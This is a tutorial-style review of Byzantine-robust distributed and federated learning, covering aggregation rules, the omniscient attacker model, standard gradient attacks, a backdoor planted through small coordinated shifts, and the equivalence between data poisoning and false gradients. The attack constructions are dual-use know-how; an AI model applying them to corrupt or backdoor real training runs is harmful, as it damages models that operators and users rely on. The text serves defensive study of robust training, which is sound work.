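# Robust distributed learning as a defence: the workers' update rule and the server's aggregation rule

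## How distributed training works and where a defence can be placed

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, or worker, processes its own share of the data and sends the result to a server, which combines the results and adjusts the shared model. The server usually cannot check how a worker arrived at its result, so a broken or hostile worker can damage the model. Byzantine-resilient distributed learning is the study of how to train reliably despite such workers. A "Byzantine" worker is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. Defences act on how honest workers prepare their messages and on how the server combines the messages it receives.

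### Gradient descent on one machine and on many

A model, for this purpose, is a long list of numbers called parameters, written x. A loss function ℓ(x) measures how badly the model performs on the training data with those parameters. The gradient ∇ℓ(x) is the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes a step the opposite way:

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ ∇ℓ(x(t))

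Here t counts the steps, and γ, the step size or learning rate, scales each step. For example, if the only parameter is x and the loss is (x − 3)², the gradient is 2(x − 3). Starting from x = 0 with γ = 0.1, the gradient is −6 and x moves to 0.6. The next step moves x to 1.08, and x continues towards 3, where the gradient is zero and the loss is lowest.

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through the whole dataset at every step, which is too slow when the dataset is large. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from one randomly drawn example, and mini-batch SGD averages the gradients of a small random subset. These estimates are correct on average, but any single estimate has some error. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues note in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that using a mini-batch divides the standard deviation of this error by the square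 root of the batch size. Making the batch four times as large therefore halves this standard deviation but takes four times the computation.

Distributed SGD shares the work among n workers. Pinot and Gupta (2023) describe three settings for it in their tutorial *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*. A company may split one large dataset across the machines of a datacentre, for speed and storage. Several organisations may train a model together while each keeps its data at home. Or the workers may be personal devices such as phones, each with little computing power and with data unlike its neighbour's. When the data stay with their owners, the arrangement goes by the name of federated learning. One round looks much the same in all three:

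1. The server sends the current parameters x(t) to every worker.
2. Worker i draws a mini-batch from its own data and computes a gradient gᵢ(t).
3. Each worker sends its gradient to the server.
4. The server averages the n gradients and takes a step: x(t+1) = x(t) − γ · (g₁(t) + … + gₙ(t)) / n.

Then the next round begins. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable and that the rounds are synchronous. If a worker's message does not arrive, their server uses a vector of zeros instead.

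Averaging reduces error because independent errors partly cancel. The average of n honest gradients has 1/n the error variance of a single gradient. In the textbook result that Pinot and Gupta cite for well-behaved losses, the error remaining after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/(nT), so doubling the number of workers halves it. Any replacement for the average risks losing some of this benefit.

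### One false message is enough

Suppose the model has one parameter and four honest workers send the gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. Their mean is 1.1, so with γ = 0.1 the server lowers the parameter by 0.11. If a fifth worker sends −20, the mean becomes −3.12 and the server raises the parameter by 0.312, almost three times as far as the honest step and in the wrong direction.

The fifth worker can also set the server's average to any value it chooses. If S is the sum of the honest gradients, n is the number of workers and u is the average the fifth worker wants, it sends n·u − S. With S = 4.4 and n = 5, sending −4.4 makes the average exactly zero, and training stands still. Sending −9.9 makes the average −1.1, the exact reverse of the honest workers' average of 1.1. The same arithmetic works separately in every coordinate, so one worker can choose the entire update even in a model with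 billions of parameters. To do this, the worker must know what the honest workers sent, as the field's standard attacker does.

Weighting the workers unequally does not help. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server uses any linear combination of the messages with non-zero weights, a single Byzantine worker can make it select any vector. The proof uses the construction above, with the weights included. Giving the bad worker a weight of zero would prevent this, but the server would have to know which worker is bad.

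Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) point out in their overview *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* that, with many workers, the trick requires a very large false message, which is easy to notice. A message of −20 does stand out among numbers near 1, but an attacker with modest aims can send something less noticeable. To pull the average from 1.1 down to 0.9, the fifth worker need only send 0.1.

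### The word "Byzantine" and the older remedy

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors who may do anything. Lamport and colleagues showed that with ordinary, unsigned messages, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Distributed learning with a trusted server is easier in one respect, because a Byzantine worker cannot tell different workers different things, and the usual assumption is only that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine.

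The story stands for computers with faulty parts. Lamport and colleagues describe replication as the remedy, in which several processors perform the same computation and a majority vote decides the result. This works because the non-faulty processors all start from the same input and so produce the same output.

Blanchard and colleagues consider two ways to apply replication to training. In the first, all machines agree on a sample of data and each computes the update from it, so every machine repeats the heavy computation that distribution was meant to divide. In the second, the machines vote only on which proposed update to adopt, so none of them can tell whether the proposer computed it from real data.

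Coding theory can organise this repetition but cannot eliminate it. In *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), several workers compute each gradient and the server decodes the true sum from their answers. The resulting model is identical to the one that training without an attacker would produce, which is a stronger guarantee than any robust average offers. Chen and colleagues also proved that recovering the exact sum despite f Byzantine workers requires at least 2f + 1 copies of each data sample, which means three copies for one such worker and eleven for five.

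Within a datacentre, an operator may decide to accept that overhead. When the data are private, the option disappears. A hospital that joins a training run to keep its records in-house cannot give them to two competitors for checking, and the same applies to the messages on a phone. Each worker is then the only one able to compute its own gradient. The server has no second result to check it against, so it can only judge each worker's message by comparing it with the others.

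### The two points of defence

The four steps of the round can be put in a more general form:

x(t+1) = x(t) − γ F(m₁, …, mₙ)

In this formula, mᵢ is the message worker i sends, and F is the function the server uses to combine the n messages into one vector. In plain distributed SGD, each mᵢ is the worker's latest gradient and F is the average, but both can be chosen differently.

The update rule is how a worker turns its gradients into the message mᵢ. The aggregation rule, or aggregator, is the function F, such as a median or trimmed mean. The server step is what the server does with the output of F, here a plain step of size γ. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides a round similarly. In its formulation, an honest worker may send any non-negative weighted combination of its present and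 past gradients. Special cases include the single gradient, the mini-batch gradient and momentum.

A server with its own clean dataset could also score each message against that dataset. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) exclude such methods from *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, arguing that the dataset is often unavailable in practice.

The update rule binds only the honest workers, and a Byzantine worker ignores it. It can still help defend against false messages by bringing the honest messages closer together, which makes false ones easier to detect. When the four honest messages are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, a false message of 0.8 matches one of them, and the server cannot tell from the five numbers which 0.8 is false. The false message lowers the average from 1.1 to 1.04, a small bias that an attacker can apply again in every round. If a better update rule had brought the honest messages to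 1.09, 1.10, 1.10 and 1.11, with the same mean, the false 0.8 would stand well apart from them, and even a simple aggregator could discount it.

The update rule that the literature has studied most for this purpose is momentum. Each worker keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that:

mᵢ(t) = β mᵢ(t−1) + (1 − β) gᵢ(t), with mᵢ(0) = 0

The number β (0 ≤ β < 1) is the weight on past gradients. With β = 0, the worker sends its latest gradient, as in plain SGD. With β = 0.9, a worker whose running average is 1.0 and whose new gradient is 2.0 sends 1.1, which reflects only a tenth of the jump. In general, the message is (1 − β) times the sum gᵢ(t) + β gᵢ(t−1) + β² gᵢ(t−2) + …, so a gradient's weight shrinks by a factor of β at each step. At β = 0.99, the newest gradient has a weight of only 1 per cent.

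Pinot and Gupta trace momentum to work by Polyak in 1964, which aimed to speed up noise-free optimisation. A high β makes the average steadier but somewhat out of date, because the older gradients in it were computed at earlier parameters. In worker momentum, each worker averages its gradients before sending them, so the aggregator receives smoothed messages. The server can instead average after aggregation, which is called server momentum, but the aggregator then has to handle the raw messages.

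### Why honest workers disagree

If every honest worker computed an exact gradient on the same data, all honest messages would be identical. Pinot and Gupta observe that a majority vote would then suffice as the aggregator. Aggregation is difficult only because honest workers send different messages, which they do for two reasons.

Gradient noise is the error that a worker makes because it looks at a small random batch. Write Lᵢ(x) for the average loss on all of worker i's data, so that ∇Lᵢ(x) is the worker's true gradient. The standard assumption is that the estimate gᵢ is correct on average and that its expected squared distance from the truth is bounded:

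E ‖gᵢ − ∇Lᵢ(x)‖² ≤ σ²

Larger batches reduce the noise directly. Momentum reduces it by pooling the batches of many rounds, without extra computation in any one of them.

Heterogeneity is disagreement between the true gradients themselves, because the workers hold different data. Let L(x) be the average of Lᵢ(x) over the honest workers. Ruan and colleagues use a two-part bound on how far the honest gradients lie from their common mean:

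average over honest i of ‖∇Lᵢ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L(x)‖²

Two examples show what the constants G and B measure. If one honest worker has the loss x²/2 and another has (x − 2)²/2, their gradients are x and x − 2. Each is at distance 1 from the mean, x − 1, for every x, so G = 1 and B = 0. At x = 1, which minimises the average loss, the gradients point in opposite directions and differ as much as they do anywhere else. If the losses are instead x²/2 and 3x²/2, the gradients x and 3x are at distance |x| from their mean, 2x, so G = 0 and B = 1/2. Both losses have their minimum at x = 0. The gradients differ only in size, and the difference shrinks to zero as the model approaches that minimum.

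Many earlier analyses kept only the constant G. Ruan and colleagues object that this version fails even for simple least-squares regression, where the gap between workers' gradients can grow without limit as the model moves away from the solution.

Noise and heterogeneity both help an attacker, because they widen the range within which a false message looks ordinary. They pose different problems for a defender. A worker can average away its noise over time, but if its data are unusual, averaging will not bring its gradient into line with the others. Heterogeneity can also cause a defence to exclude honest workers. The worker that sent 1.5 may be the only one with data on a rare disease, and an aggregator that discards outlying messages would remove what that worker had to contribute.

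### The goal, and the evidence on it

Nearly all of this work aims to make the honest workers' average loss L small. Byzantine workers' data do not count towards L, because those data are unknown and may not exist. For neural networks, L has many local minima and no practical method is guaranteed to find the lowest, so the theorems concern reaching a point x where ‖∇L(x)‖² is small, meaning that no small step from x would reduce L much. The server does not need to identify the bad workers to meet this goal. But meeting it does not rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs absent from the honest workers' data, because such a behaviour would not change L or its gradient.

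Shi and colleagues split the distance from this goal into an optimisation error, which falls towards zero as training continues, and a Byzantine error, which does not and so forms an error floor. Most disputes about update rules and aggregation rules concern how high that floor is and whether gradient noise, heterogeneity or the aggregator causes it.

The evidence on these disputes comes from proofs, experiments and reports on deployed systems. Some proofs bound how far an aggregator's output can lie from the honest mean in a single round. Impossibility proofs establish errors that no method of a given class can avoid. Equivalence proofs show when two methods that look different amount to the same thing, and convergence proofs bound the final gradient after a whole training run with a given pair of update and aggregation rules. Controlled experiments, usually small, train real models under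 staged attacks. Pinot and Gupta's demonstration, for example, has 15 workers, up to five of them Byzantine, learning to recognise handwritten digits. Reports from production systems and open training networks are scarcer, but they provide evidence about which attackers a deployed system actually has to face, which is assumed in the proofs.

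## The all-knowing attacker: the standard threat model and its link to data poisoning

Every proof about robust training fixes in advance what the Byzantine workers can know and do. The usual choice is a single attacker who knows almost everything about the system and whom the literature calls omniscient. Blanchard and colleagues set out most of this model in 2017, and Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, still work with nearly the same one. Its terms are these:

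- The attacker controls at most f of the n workers, and f is less than n/2. The server knows the bound f but not which workers are Byzantine, and their true number may be smaller.
- The Byzantine workers collude, so the attacker can plan all their messages together.
- The attacker knows the model, the aggregation rule and every honest message, including those of the current round. The Byzantine workers can therefore wait for the honest messages before choosing their own.
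- A Byzantine worker may send any vector, whether or not any data could have produced it.
- The attacker cannot alter the server or the honest machines.
- The same workers usually stay Byzantine from start to finish.

Papers differ on whether the set of Byzantine workers can change during training. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) fixes the set for the whole run, whereas *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) lets it change from round to round. This matters for any defence that judges workers by their past messages, because those messages reveal little about future behaviour if a different worker misbehaves each round.

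Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) point out in *A Little Is Enough* that an attacker who intercepts the traffic between a worker and the server has the same power over that worker's message as one who owns the machine.

Collusion makes the attacker considerably stronger. Blanchard and colleagues show that a server that picks the one message with the smallest total squared distance to all the others can withstand one Byzantine worker but not two. If the honest messages are again 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, one Byzantine worker can send 10 while a second sends 45.6 to bring the mean of all six messages to exactly 10. No point has a smaller total squared distance to a set of numbers than their mean, so the server picks 10, about nine times the honest mean of 1.1.

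Proofs use this worst case because a guarantee against it covers every weaker attacker and every accidental fault. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and skewed data samples as causes of Byzantine behaviour, and nobody could write down a probability distribution for all such faults. A worst-case proof requires no such distribution, because the false vectors may depend on the honest ones in any way. It also holds if the attacker knows how the defence works. Malinovsky and colleagues likewise place no limits on the attacker because robustness in this field normally means worst-case robustness.

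### The standard test attacks

Researchers cannot test a defence against every possible vector, so they use a short list of attacks. Here ḡ denotes the mean of the honest messages in the current round, and s denotes their coordinate-wise standard deviation, which measures how much the honest workers disagree about each parameter. For the four honest messages above, ḡ is 1.1 and s is about 0.25.

| Attack | What a Byzantine worker sends | Example |
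|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | The negative of its own gradient | −1.1, if its gradient is 1.1 |
| Label flipping | An ordinary gradient, computed on wrongly labelled data | Depends on the data |
| A Little Is Enough | ḡ − z·s, or ḡ + z·s, for a small number z | 0.85, with z = 1 |
| Inner-product manipulation | −ε·ḡ, for a positive number ε | −0.11, with ε = 0.1 |
| Mimic | A copy of one honest worker's message | 1.5, copied from the fourth worker |

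Sign flipping and label flipping need no knowledge of the other workers. In the usual version of label flipping for handwritten digits, a worker changes each label k to 9 − k, so a 2 becomes a 7, and otherwise follows the protocol. Label flipping is therefore a form of data poisoning, an attack in which a worker corrupts only its training data.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation as the honest mean ḡ plus a multiple c of an attack direction. For A Little Is Enough, the direction is −s and the paper uses c = 1. For inner-product manipulation, the direction is −ḡ, so the message is (1 − c)·ḡ, which is −0.1·ḡ at the paper's choice of c = 1.1. Karimireddy and colleagues class both as time-coupled attacks, in which the bias in any one round is small and hard to detect but accumulates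 because it points the same way every time. Impossibility proofs address whether a server without memory can resist such a bias at all.

Karimireddy and colleagues designed the mimic attack for settings where workers have different data distributions. All the Byzantine workers copy the same honest worker in every round, which gives that worker's data too much weight relative to the others'. No filter can tell the copies from the original. To choose which worker to copy, the attacker in *FedSECA* (2024) finds the direction in which the honest gradients vary most over a warm-up period and picks the worker furthest along it. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025), the attacker instead picks the outlying honest worker with the most honest neighbours, so that even more extreme honest messages hide the copies. The same paper tests its defence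 against all five attacks in the table, which remain a standard suite.

### The first experiments with small biases

Baruch and colleagues set out to show that an attacker can do damage with messages close to the honest ones, contrary to the assumption behind early defences. Their attacker shifts every parameter slightly, after computing the largest shift that should go unnoticed.

The computation assumes that the honest values of each parameter follow a normal distribution. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, the attacker needs two honest workers whose values lie further out than its own. Those two values and the 24 false ones then form a majority of 26, so the median falls on the false value. Baruch and colleagues choose z so that a fraction (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96 of a normal distribution lies below z standard deviations, which gives z = 1.75. This is somewhat optimistic, because on average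 only about one of the 26 honest workers would lie beyond 1.75 standard deviations. In their experiments they used z no higher than 1.5.

The attacker also needs less knowledge than the standard model allows. If the workers' data are similar, the Byzantine workers can compute honest gradients on their own data and use them to estimate ḡ and s, without seeing the honest workers' messages.

Baruch and colleagues tested three defences and plain averaging. Trimmed mean drops extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum selects the message that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of messages, then applies a trimmed mean to them. The experiments used 51 workers to train models on MNIST (handwritten digits, with a network of about 80,000 parameters) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, with a network of about a million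 parameters). Without an attack, the models reached 96.1 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 59.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

They first applied the shift to all the workers, with no defence in place, to learn how large it must be to do harm. A shift of one standard deviation lowered accuracy to 82.4 per cent on MNIST and to 20.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task, since the workers' updates vary more on photographs than on digits, which makes one standard deviation a larger distance.

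They then corrupted only 20 per cent of the workers on CIFAR-10, again with a shift of one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66 per cent under Krum, 52 per cent under Bulyan, 45 per cent under trimmed mean and 28 per cent under plain averaging. These are relative falls, so the model trained with Krum kept an accuracy of about 20 per cent. Corrupting only 5 per cent of the workers was enough to reduce accuracy under Krum by a third. On MNIST, 12 corrupted workers with z = 1.5 harmed training under every rule. Their formula gives a z of only about 0.6 for 12 corrupted workers out of 51, so the attack worked outside the range for which they had derived it.

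Krum is vulnerable because the false vectors are identical. If the honest values are independent with variance σ² in each coordinate, two honest vectors differ by about 2σ² per coordinate in squared distance. A false vector at z = 1 differs from an honest one by the same amount, with σ² from the shift and σ² from the honest worker's noise. But the false vector also has f − 1 exact copies at distance zero, so its nearest neighbours are closer overall than any honest worker's, and Krum selects it.

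Plain averaging did best because it diluted the attack. When 24 per cent of workers shift their messages by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. Averaging is still unsafe, because a single large message can defeat it. But the result means that a rule that discards outliers can do worse than no defence if the attacker's messages are close to most of the others and honest workers' messages lie further out.

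The same method can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. Baruch and colleagues used a bright square in the corner of an image as the trigger and kept the shift near 0.2 standard deviations. With 12 of 51 workers corrupted, the CIFAR-10 models assigned 81 to 95 per cent of images with the square to the attacker's class under the three defences, compared with 7 per cent under averaging. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 52 to 56 per cent. An operator who had never trained the model before might not notice the loss.

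Xie and colleagues also studied small biases, but from a different argument. Earlier theorems bounded the distance between the aggregator's output and the true gradient. For the loss to fall, however, the inner product of the two must not be negative. Near the end of training the true gradient is almost zero, so a vector close to it can easily point the opposite way.

Two of their examples are small enough to check by hand. In the first, the honest messages are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five numbers is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. In the second, which uses Krum, the honest messages are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Because the three identical messages are at zero distance from one another, Krum selects −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

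Xie and colleagues also proved a condition under which such an attack on the median must succeed. If there is one fewer Byzantine worker than honest workers, and all the Byzantine workers place their values below the honest ones, the median is the smallest honest value. On average this lies at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below the true gradient, where σ is here the standard deviation in one coordinate. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the attack therefore reverses any coordinate whose true gradient is smaller than about 0.29σ. As training converges, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise does not, so the median becomes easier to attack.

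Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and 25 workers, and in every round they replaced a new random selection of honest gradients with −ε·ḡ. Against the median they replaced 12 (48 per cent). Training failed for the positive values of ε they tried, 0.1 and 10, and stalled at ε = 0. Against Krum they replaced 11 (44 per cent), and training failed for small values of ε and at ε = 1, but not at ε = 10. Both fractions are close to the theoretical maximum that each rule can tolerate, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary conditions than that of Baruch and colleagues, who needed 20 per cent or less.

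The size of ε explains why earlier tests had missed the problem. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against a very long opposite vector, which amounts to a large ε, and Krum handles that case well. Earlier experiments on the median had used label flipping, and Xie and colleagues suggest that gradients from flipped labels fall on both sides of the honest values and partly cancel. Both defences had passed their designers' tests despite the problem, so surviving the five attacks in the table does not show that a defence would survive others.

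The mimic attack works without false gradients or a large group of attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. When all workers had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent under every aggregation rule tested. When the workers' data differed, accuracy was 93 per cent with plain averaging, but fell to 79 per cent with the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all messages), 64 per cent with the coordinate-wise median and 37 per cent with Krum.

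### Can poisoned data do the same damage?

An obvious objection to the standard model is that most machines in a company's datacentre, and most phones running the company's own app, run the code they are supposed to run. A user may feed such a machine bad data, but it is unclear why the machine would send an arbitrary vector that no data could produce, or how it would have access to what the other workers sent.

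The attack of Baruch and colleagues can work without the honest workers' messages, which at least partly answers the question about the attacker's knowledge. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) address the question about arbitrary vectors in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can only choose its training data can move the shared model to any point that the attacker could reach by sending false gradients.

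Their setting is personalised federated learning, in which each worker i keeps its own local model θᵢ and all workers share a global model ρ. An autocomplete system might work this way, with a common model that adapts to each user. Training minimises the sum over workers of

(loss of θᵢ on worker i's data) + λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖²

The second term is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps each local model close to the global one. As λ goes to infinity, the local models become identical and the system becomes ordinary federated learning. In each round, worker i sends the gradient of its penalty, 2λ(ρ − θᵢ), and the server sums these gradients and uses the result to update the global model.

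The theorem rests on a property called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which goes back to Valiant in 1984. Suppose each honest worker has a preferred model and labels its data accordingly, possibly with some noise. Farhadkhani and colleagues call a system locally PAC* if, for any error ε, any failure probability p, and any data from the other workers, there is a number of honestly labelled points beyond which the worker's learned local model lies within ε of its preferred one with probability at least 1 − p. The asterisk indicates that the definition ignores computation time.

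Any participant would want this property, because without it a user could supply more and more data and still not get a model that fits. But the attacker can exploit it by pretending to prefer any model and supplying data to match, because the system cannot detect which model a worker really prefers.

The conversion runs from a false gradient to a false model and then to false data:

1. Begin with a gradient attack that settles down, so that the false gradient approaches a fixed vector g and the global model approaches the attacker's target.
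2. Find the local model that would produce g honestly. With the penalty above, this is the target minus g/(2λ).
3. Label a large number of data points as that local model would label them, and train on them according to the protocol. Local PAC* learning ensures that the worker's local model ends up close to the false one, and the global model then ends up close to the target.

Suppose the four honest workers from the earlier example have so much data that their local models stay at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, and a fifth worker wants the global model ρ to be 2. At ρ = 2 the honest gradients add up to 2λ(8 − 4.4) = 7.2λ, so the attacker must send −7.2λ to hold the model there. This gradient corresponds to a false local model of 2 + 7.2λ/(2λ) = 5.6, which brings the average of the five local models to 2. If the task is to predict y from x by the rule y = θx, the attacker fills its dataset with points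 for which y = 5.6x, and its machine can then run the official code unmodified.

Because of the equivalence, impossibility results for false gradients also apply to false data. No algorithm can guarantee robustness against poisoned data when half or more of the workers are malicious. Even with fewer malicious workers, disagreement among honest workers limits what an algorithm can guarantee. Let D be the largest distance between two honest workers' preferred models, and let f of the n workers be malicious. No algorithm can guarantee that the global model stays within C·D of the honest average if C is less than f/(n − f), however much data the honest workers supply. The guaranteed distance therefore cannot be smaller than a quarter of D with one malicious worker in five, or two-thirds of D with two in five. These limits apply to robust algorithms too, because the impossibility proofs already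 use attackers who behave as honest workers with other preferences would.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested one attacker against ten honest workers, who each held 6,000 MNIST images. The attacker wanted the global model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, with 9 read as 0. They first designed a gradient attack that works without seeing the honest workers' messages. The attacker calculates the sum of the others' last gradients from the change in the global model, then sends the gradient that would move the model to the target if the others sent the same gradients again. They then converted this gradient attack into a data poisoning attack. With 2,000 poisoned images, 3.3 per cent of the honest total, the attacker made the global model relabel the digits as planned.

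The images were random patterns rather than photographs of digits. The attacker chose them near the boundaries where the false model gives all labels about the same probability, because labels there provide the most information about a model. Some pixel values lay outside the range of a real image. A version with valid pixels worked equally well but needed considerably more data. A server that could inspect the data would detect either kind, but in federated learning the data stay with the worker.

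### Conditions on the equivalence

The theorem requires a constant learning rate and convex losses, which have no local minima apart from the global one. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the PAC* property for linear and logistic regression. Deep networks generally lack it, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function they compute, so no single set of parameters can be the preferred one. The argument still applies if all layers but the last are frozen, provided the attacker can construct an input that produces any internal representation it needs. Farhadkhani and colleagues report a successful attack of this kind on the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network.

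The theorem shows that an attack can be converted into data poisoning only if the attack converges. It doesn't cover an attacker who keeps adapting its message to what the honest workers have just sent, or one who wants to stop training from settling. It also compares only the models at the end of training. Finally, the attacker must be free to supply as many data points as it needs, which a limit on each worker's contribution would prevent.

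Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, add that the result concerns plain averaging, which offers no protection against Byzantine workers. This is true of the server step, which adds up the gradients. But the theorem also covers penalties that limit each worker's gradient to a length of at most λ, which is a mild form of robustness. With such a penalty, the gradient attack in the MNIST experiment failed. The equivalence still holds there because the limit weakens both kinds of attacker equally.

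In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) study servers with a robust aggregator and ask whether a defence against Byzantine workers is stronger than necessary when poisoned data are the only real threat. They compare the best guarantee any method can offer against each threat, rather than converting one attack into another.

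They begin with a lower bound. Suppose the data are single numbers and each worker's loss is a multiple of (x − its number)², so that the best model is the average of the honest numbers. Four workers hold 0 and one holds 4. If the worker with 4 has poisoned data, the right answer is 0. But perhaps that worker is honest and one of the workers with 0 is not. The honest numbers are then 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the right answer is 1. Every worker follows the protocol in both cases and the server receives the same messages, so it must be wrong by at least one half in one of them. In general form, the bound is that no method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

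(f/n) · G²/μ

Here G² is the bound on heterogeneity, with B = 0, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum.

Farhadkhani and colleagues then prove that a known method, worker momentum with a coordinate-wise trimmed mean, reaches an error of this same order against fully Byzantine workers, which can send arbitrary vectors. Its final error is therefore at most a constant factor larger than that of the best defence against poisoned data alone.

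The match covers only losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ‖∇L(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(x) − L*), where L* is the lowest possible loss. This class includes some non-convex functions, but Farhadkhani and colleagues leave open whether the result extends beyond it. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of rounds agree only when the loss curves about equally in all directions, and they conjecture that the lower bound can be tightened. They also consider only attackers who want to raise the overall loss, which leaves out backdoors.

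They also compare poisoning all of a few workers' data with poisoning a little of every worker's data. If b of each worker's m data points are corrupt, this adds an error of order (b/m)·σ²/μ, where σ² is the variance of the gradients within one worker's data. Wholly poisoned workers add an error of order (f/n)·G²/μ. When G² is large, concentrating the same share of bad data in a few workers does more harm than spreading it out.

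### Generalisation separates the two threats

These results are about the loss on the honest workers' data or, when workers draw fresh examples in every round, on the distributions they draw from. In practice a worker usually reuses a fixed dataset, and a model can fit that dataset well yet do badly on new examples. The generalisation error is the difference between the loss on new examples and the loss on the training data. Boudou and colleagues prove that Byzantine workers can make this error larger than poisoned workers can.

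They measure it through uniform stability: replace a single example in an honest worker's dataset, run the training again, and ask how much the trained model's loss on any one example can change. If the answer is always small, the generalisation error is small too. Their aggregator is SMEA, which averages the n − f messages that agree best with one another. With a convex loss, step size γ, T rounds, m examples per worker and a limit C on the length of any honest gradient, the largest possible change is of the following order:

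- under data poisoning, γC²T · [ f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) ]
- under Byzantine workers, at least γC²T · √(f/(n − 2f)), when f is n/3 or more

The term with m is the ordinary effect of changing one example. It shrinks as the workers collect more data, but the terms from the malicious workers do not. The ratio between the two threats grows as f approaches n/2. Ignoring constant factors, it is 2 when five of the 15 workers are malicious and about 3 when seven are.

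The proof describes an attack that poisoned data could not reproduce. Of 15 workers, five are Byzantine. In every round, five honest workers send C, the other five honest workers send −C, and the Byzantine workers send 2C. The ten messages at C and 2C have a smaller variance than the ten honest messages, so SMEA keeps them, discards the honest messages at −C, and returns 1.5C. This is larger than any honest gradient can be, so no data point could produce it.

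The Byzantine workers can also see the honest messages. If one example in an honest worker's dataset changes, the honest average changes slightly, and the Byzantine workers react by sending an enormous value. SMEA then excludes them and averages the honest workers' gradients, which nearly cancel, so the model hardly changes. Changing one example therefore leads to an entirely different training run. A poisoned worker cannot send an enormous value, because the loss function limits the size of its gradients, or react to the honest messages, because it must choose its dataset before training begins.

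The 2024 result is consistent with this. An optimisation proof bounds how far the server's step is from the right direction, and in the worst case false data and false vectors cause equally large errors. A stability analysis compares two whole training runs, and the limits on a poisoned worker affect that comparison.

The extent of the separation is less clear. The lower bound is for SMEA and a loss function built for the purpose. Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for f below n/3, and they leave open whether the gap in that range is more than a constant factor. In a simulation with 15 workers, however, the Byzantine attack caused a larger generalisation error than data poisoning for every f from one to seven. They leave the stability of momentum methods to future work.

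The distinction between Byzantine and poisoned workers matters in practice because an operator can stop workers from sending arbitrary vectors. Boudou and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a worker show that its update follows from a dataset it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. A Byzantine worker could then do no more than a poisoned one. This could improve the model's performance on new examples. For the losses covered by the 2024 lower bound, however, it would not reduce the order of the error floor due to heterogeneity, so the server would still need a robust aggregator.

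## Proofs about a single round: what each aggregation rule guarantees

In each round the aggregator receives n vectors, up to f of them false, and should return a vector close to the mean of the honest ones. A single-round proof bounds the distance between the aggregator's output and that mean, whatever false vectors the attacker sends. The proof treats the aggregator as a mathematical function, so it applies to any model and any data, but it covers only one step of training.

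### Rules that treat each parameter separately

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values for each parameter. If fewer than half of the values are false, the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values of each parameter and averages the other n − 2f. Any false value left after trimming lies between two honest values.

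The median and the trimmed mean both need little computation. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives the median as on the order of dn operations, where d is the number of parameters. The trimmed mean takes on the order of dn log n, because the server has to sort the values.

Aggregating each parameter separately can produce a vector that resembles none of the messages. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every coordinate is 0, so the model does not move, even though each worker sent a step of length 1.

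### Rules that compare whole vectors

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the n messages. A remote message pulls on it no harder than a near one, whereas the mean minimises the total squared distance, so a message pulls on it in proportion to its distance. For the three vectors above, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as their mean. No formula gives the point directly, so the server approximates it iteratively, which takes on the order of dn + d/ε² operations for a precision of ε. The federated learning method robust federated averaging (RFA) uses this rule.

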